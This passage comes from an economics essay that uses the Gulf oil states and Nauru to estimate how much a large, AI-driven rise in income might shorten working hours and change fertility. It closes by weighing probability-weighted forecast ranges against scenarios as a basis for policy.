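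A citizen who wanted a full share of the oil money therefore had a reason to take a government job and little reason to take any other. Hertog (2014), in *Arab Gulf States*, explains that private firms could hire migrants who were cheap and easy to control, while public jobs drew citizens away. Young people often stayed unemployed while they waited for a government post. Participation in the Gulf depends heavily on how governments pay out the money, so it is weaker evidence of how much citizens would choose to work if the money came without a job.

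Customs and policies matter too. bpb attributes low participation partly to early retirement from public jobs and the belief that many occupations are unsuitable for women. Such beliefs can weaken quickly. Between 2013 and 2024, the participation rate of Saudi women rose from 16.4% to 36.0%, while that of Saudi men rose only from 64.6% to 66.2%. The Economic Research Forum, a research network, notes that Saudi Arabia can't afford a public job for every citizen who wants one and has used quotas and subsidies to move people into private firms.

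The statistics are also poor. The labour force participation rate of Omani men in 2020 was 40.7% according to one official series and 70.6% according to that year's census. A forecaster could use these figures to argue either that unearned wealth makes men stop working or that it doesn't.

Fertility in the Gulf stayed high during the first oil boom and then fell. World Bank figures in FRED's *Fertility Rate, Total for Qatar* show 6.5 births per woman in 1960 and 5.9 in 1974. *The Fertility Revolution of the Arab Countries Following the Arab Spring* reports that Tunisia and Lebanon were the only Arab countries where fertility fell markedly during the 1970s, and that it began falling in nearly all the others in the mid-1980s. Countries with and without oil followed much the same path, so oil wealth probably didn't determine when fertility began to fall.

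According to Gulf House, Saudi women now have about two children on average, down from nearly four 20 years earlier. *Population grows, but citizen birth rate drops* (Gulf News, 2025) reports that births to citizens of the United Arab Emirates fell from 34,618 in 2014 to 29,926 in 2023. Winckler describes a huge number of domestic servants in the Gulf, so cheap help at home has evidently not kept families large, though they might have become even smaller without it. *Explaining the decline in fertility among citizens of the GCC countries* (2014), which analysed a 2008 household survey in the Emirates, found that the costs and benefits of children to their parents had little influence on family size.

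Gulf citizens also know that oil prices can collapse, as they did in 2014, which gives them a reason to keep a secure job. People who trusted machines to keep producing might feel freer to leave work.

### Nauru

Nauru, a Pacific island of 21 square kilometres, has twice become rich from outside income. The first boom came from phosphate, a fertiliser mined from most of the island. In the 1980s, Nauru had one of the highest incomes per person in the world, according to the Secretariat of the Pacific Community's *2002 Nauru Census Main Report* (2006). Pollock (2014) argues in *Nauru Phosphate History and the Resource Curse Narrative* that accounts of the islanders' wealth are misleading, because most of the mining profits went to the mining agencies.

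*Nauru Population Profile* (Demmke, Haberkorn and colleagues, 1999) reports that 67.9% of Nauruan adults were in the labour force in 1992, soon after the phosphate boom, and 53.9% had work. By 2002, when the phosphate was running out and the country was in serious difficulty, participation had risen to 77% and about 59% of adults had work. More people wanted jobs once they were poorer, as the income effect implies, though the 1992 figures start at age 15 and the 2002 figures at 16.

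Even then, few Nauruans worked long hours. About 30% of those in paid jobs had worked 36 hours or more in the week before the 2002 census, and nearly a fifth had worked ten hours or less. Almost half had other income, mostly rent or payments from a trust fund for landowners. But unemployment was about 23%, so many of those working short weeks may have wanted more work than they could get.

Nauru's second boom had the opposite effect on employment. Income per person grew by 4.9% a year between 2009 and 2024, enough to double it, according to Devpolicy's *Nauru's remarkable recent economic success* (2026). The money came mainly from an Australian centre for processing asylum seekers, other aid and fishing licences. Between 2011 and 2021, the share of the population with work rose from 47% to 64%, even though the share of households living mainly on wages fell from 85% to 53%.

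Nauru's government spent much of the new income on jobs, and employment in public administration almost doubled. Many Nauruans had wanted work before the boom but couldn't find it. For them, the boom ended a shortage of jobs, and any wish for more free time was too weak to show in the employment totals.

Nauruans kept having large families when they were rich. GeoRank, a website that compiles national statistics, lists fertility as 5.1 births per woman in 1968, 3.8 in 1978 and 4.2 in 1986. Demmke and colleagues estimate 4.9 for Nauruan women in 1992 and 4.0 in 1995, though with only about 240 births a year such figures fluctuate. Countries that became equally rich through industry had far smaller families by then.

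Both main explanations of small families can also account for Nauru's large ones. In Becker's theory, women have fewer children when staying at home means losing more pay, and phosphate money did not increase the pay they lost. Lutz would point to schooling, since only 59% of Nauruans aged 5 to 19 were attending school in 2002. AI abundance would reach countries where women already have many years of schooling and small families, so Nauru gives little reason to expect that payments would make families large again.

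### From elasticities to a range

Suppose AI raises average income tenfold in a country with a 40-hour week. If the income elasticity of hours worked is e, people will work 40 × 10<sup>e</sup> hours a week.

| Elasticity | Basis | New working week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Income and substitution effects cancel | 40 hours |
| −0.15 | Many countries, today and since 1800 | 28 hours |
| −0.19 | British men, 1931 to 2011 | 26 hours |
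| −0.56 | Keynes's forecast, with an eightfold rise in income | 11 hours |

The elasticity of −0.15 relates hours worked to output per hour. Converting it to an income elasticity gives about −0.18 and a 27-hour working week, which is a negligible difference here.

The two historical estimates give a working week of 26 to 28 hours, but that range is much too narrow for a forecast because it covers only the difference between two averages of the past. A better method is to divide the possible outcomes into bands, give each a weight, and find the range that contains the middle 80% of the total weight. The weights below are illustrative, since nobody has estimated them.

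| Working week after a tenfold rise in income | Weight if past patterns hold | Weight with room for an unmodelled change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 hours | 0% | 20% |
| 11 to 24 hours | 20% | 15% |
| 24 to 32 hours | 60% | 45% |
| 32 to 40 hours | 20% | 15% |
| 40 to 50 hours | 0% | 5% |
| **Median** | **28 hours** | **27 hours** |
| **80% range** | **17.5 to 36 hours** | **5.5 to 37 hours** |

If past patterns hold, the lowest band in use has 20% of the weight. Assuming the weight is spread evenly within each band, 10% of the total lies below that band's midpoint, 17.5 hours, and another 10% lies above 36 hours, the midpoint of the highest band in use.

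The last column gives a quarter of the weight to changes that no historical elasticity reflects, and reduces each of the other weights by a quarter. Most of that quarter goes to very short working weeks, in case wages collapse and payments replace them, and a little goes to weeks longer than today's, in case wages fall with no replacement. The median falls by only about an hour, but the lower limit falls by 12 hours.

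The lower limit also depends heavily on the size of the reserve. Setting aside 10% instead of 25%, divided in the same proportions, would raise the limit from 5.5 hours to about 12. Forecasters can base the middle of the range on evidence, but they have to choose the reserve by judgement. They should publish it so that others can substitute their own.

The method also works for births, but the bands would have to cover both a rise and a fall. The lottery studies imply that greater wealth slightly increases births, while births have fallen as economies have grown over the long run.

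### Probabilities or scenarios?

Some economists would call these weights meaningless. In 1921 Frank Knight distinguished risks that people can measure, such as the chance that a house burns down, from uncertainty that they can't. Keynes had come to a similar view by 1937, seven years after publishing his forecast for 2030. He gave the position of wealth owners in the society of 1970 as an example of something whose probability can't be calculated.

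The objection is partly right. AI abundance would arrive only once, so forecasters can't count past cases the way an insurer counts house fires. Hardly any forecaster has a long record of scored predictions on similar questions, either.

Planners can avoid probabilities by writing scenarios. Demmke and colleagues did this in 1999, saying they aimed to describe "what-would-happen-if" rather than make a prediction. Their three scenarios put the number of Nauruans in 2012 at 11,161, 11,693 or 12,226, depending on how fast births fell. The 2011 census counted only about 10,100 people on the island, including foreigners.

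The real figure fell below all three scenarios because they differed only in births. All three assumed rising life expectancy and zero net migration, so none allowed for large-scale emigration. Demmke and colleagues had considered worse mortality, but calculated that if mortality did not improve, the middle scenario would fall by only about 400 people. Planners who treated the lowest scenario as a safe minimum would have been as overconfident as if they had relied on a narrow probability range. Choosing which scenarios to write already involves a judgement about what is likely enough to matter.

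Scenarios are more useful for finding policies that would work in all of them. A tax on wages would raise little money if the working week fell to five hours or if pay collapsed. Korinek and Juelfs suggest relying more on other sources, such as land, which would raise revenue however much people worked. They also prefer an unconditional income to benefits that require work, since people who enjoy their jobs could keep them.

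Chan and colleagues think payments alone would not be enough. Money doesn't replace the status and purpose of a job, and people who depend on a government for all their income may lose the power to object when it changes the terms. They recommend offering a range of alternatives, including volunteering and publicly funded jobs. Some of these could take little time, since studies of older adults find benefits from as little as one or two hours of volunteering a week. That evidence comes mostly from people who had already finished a career, so it may not apply to young people who never start one.

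Even a policy that works in every scenario costs money, so deciding whether to pay for it requires some estimate of how likely each scenario is. Suppose a programme costs £1 billion and would save £10 billion if paid work collapsed. It is worth buying if the chance of a collapse is above 10%. If some of a government's advisers put the chance at 20% and others at 40%, the government can ignore the disagreement, because either figure justifies the programme. If their estimates run from 5% to 20%, the decision depends on who is right, and the government might do better to start with a smaller programme that it could expand if wages began to fall.
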